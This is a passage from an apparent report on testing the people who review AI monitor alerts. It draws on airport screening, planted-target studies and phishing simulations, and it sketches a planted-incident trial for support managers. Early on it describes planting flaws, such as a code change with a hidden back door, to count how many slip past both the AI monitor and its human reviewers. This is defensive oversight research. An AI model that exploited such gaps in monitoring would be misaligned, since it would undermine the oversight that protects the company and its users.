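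These formulas are only a starting point because they cover hits but not d', and they don't account for some incidents being harder to judge than others. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises simulating the experiment when samples are small or outcomes are very rare or very common.

### Testing operators at work

Even a good experiment can't recreate an ordinary working week, so companies should also test operators on the job. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies have begun testing their monitors by planting failures in records of agents' work, but that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. It proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both the monitor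 and the reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar test for approval requests.

Airports have long tested screeners by inserting fake weapons into X-rays of luggage, a method called threat image projection. The software records whether the screener spots each one and gives feedback. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

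The real hit rate is probably lower. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these planted images, they judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners, because screeners who score higher also do better on a certification test. Similarly, one could use planted incidents to find out which of two alerts works better, even if they overstate how much real trouble operators catch.

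Planting many cases can change the behaviour a company is trying to measure. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had people search for simulated tumours. Either two people checked each image, or one person did and planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the planted targets increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing improvement in sensitivity (d').

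Warnings on simulated phishing emails, the fake scams a company sends its own staff, are closer to AI alerts. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight such emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months and randomly varied the warning above them. Employees clicked on about 10% of the emails with no warning, 3.6% of those with a short warning and 3.3% of those with a detailed one that listed reasons for suspicion. The difference between the two warnings wasn't statistically significant, which is a reason to doubt that longer explanations in AI alerts will change much. But the researchers didn't measure whether warnings also put people off legitimate emails.

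In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with over 19,500 healthcare employees and found that training cut failures by only about 2%. Employees who saw a training page after falling for a phishing email went on to click more often than those who didn't see one. The choice of email mattered far more than training, as some emails fooled 1–2% of people and others fooled 30%. A company that compared one month's results with the next could easily mistake the effect of an easier-to-spot email for progress.

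Ordinary company records don't reliably show whether phishing training works, because only people who click receive it, and they were more vulnerable to begin with. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) tries to correct for this and finds signs that training without consequences may embolden people. An operator who learns that a missed leak was only an exercise might likewise take the next alert less seriously.

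These exercises can also harm staff. Lain and colleagues' partner company cancelled one fake email imitating the chief executive because it caused confusion. Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Stress*, surveyed 408 employees and found that those who had clicked on a fake email were more stressed, and less confident of recognising phishing, than those who had reported it. Stress may have caused some of the clicks. CREST's *Phishing your staff* advises companies not to run such tests in secret or punish people who fail.

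A company with 86 support managers could apply these lessons by giving half of them the repaired alert and planting one incident a week for 20 weeks. It would tell managers about the programme but not the dates, and randomly assign the same incidents to both groups so that neither got easier ones. Each export would contain invented customers and go to an address the company owns, so pressing "Send the email anyway" would do no damage. The company could measure the hit rate from the planted incidents. To measure the false-alarm rate, it would have to investigate its ordinary alerts and count how often managers interrupted harmless work.
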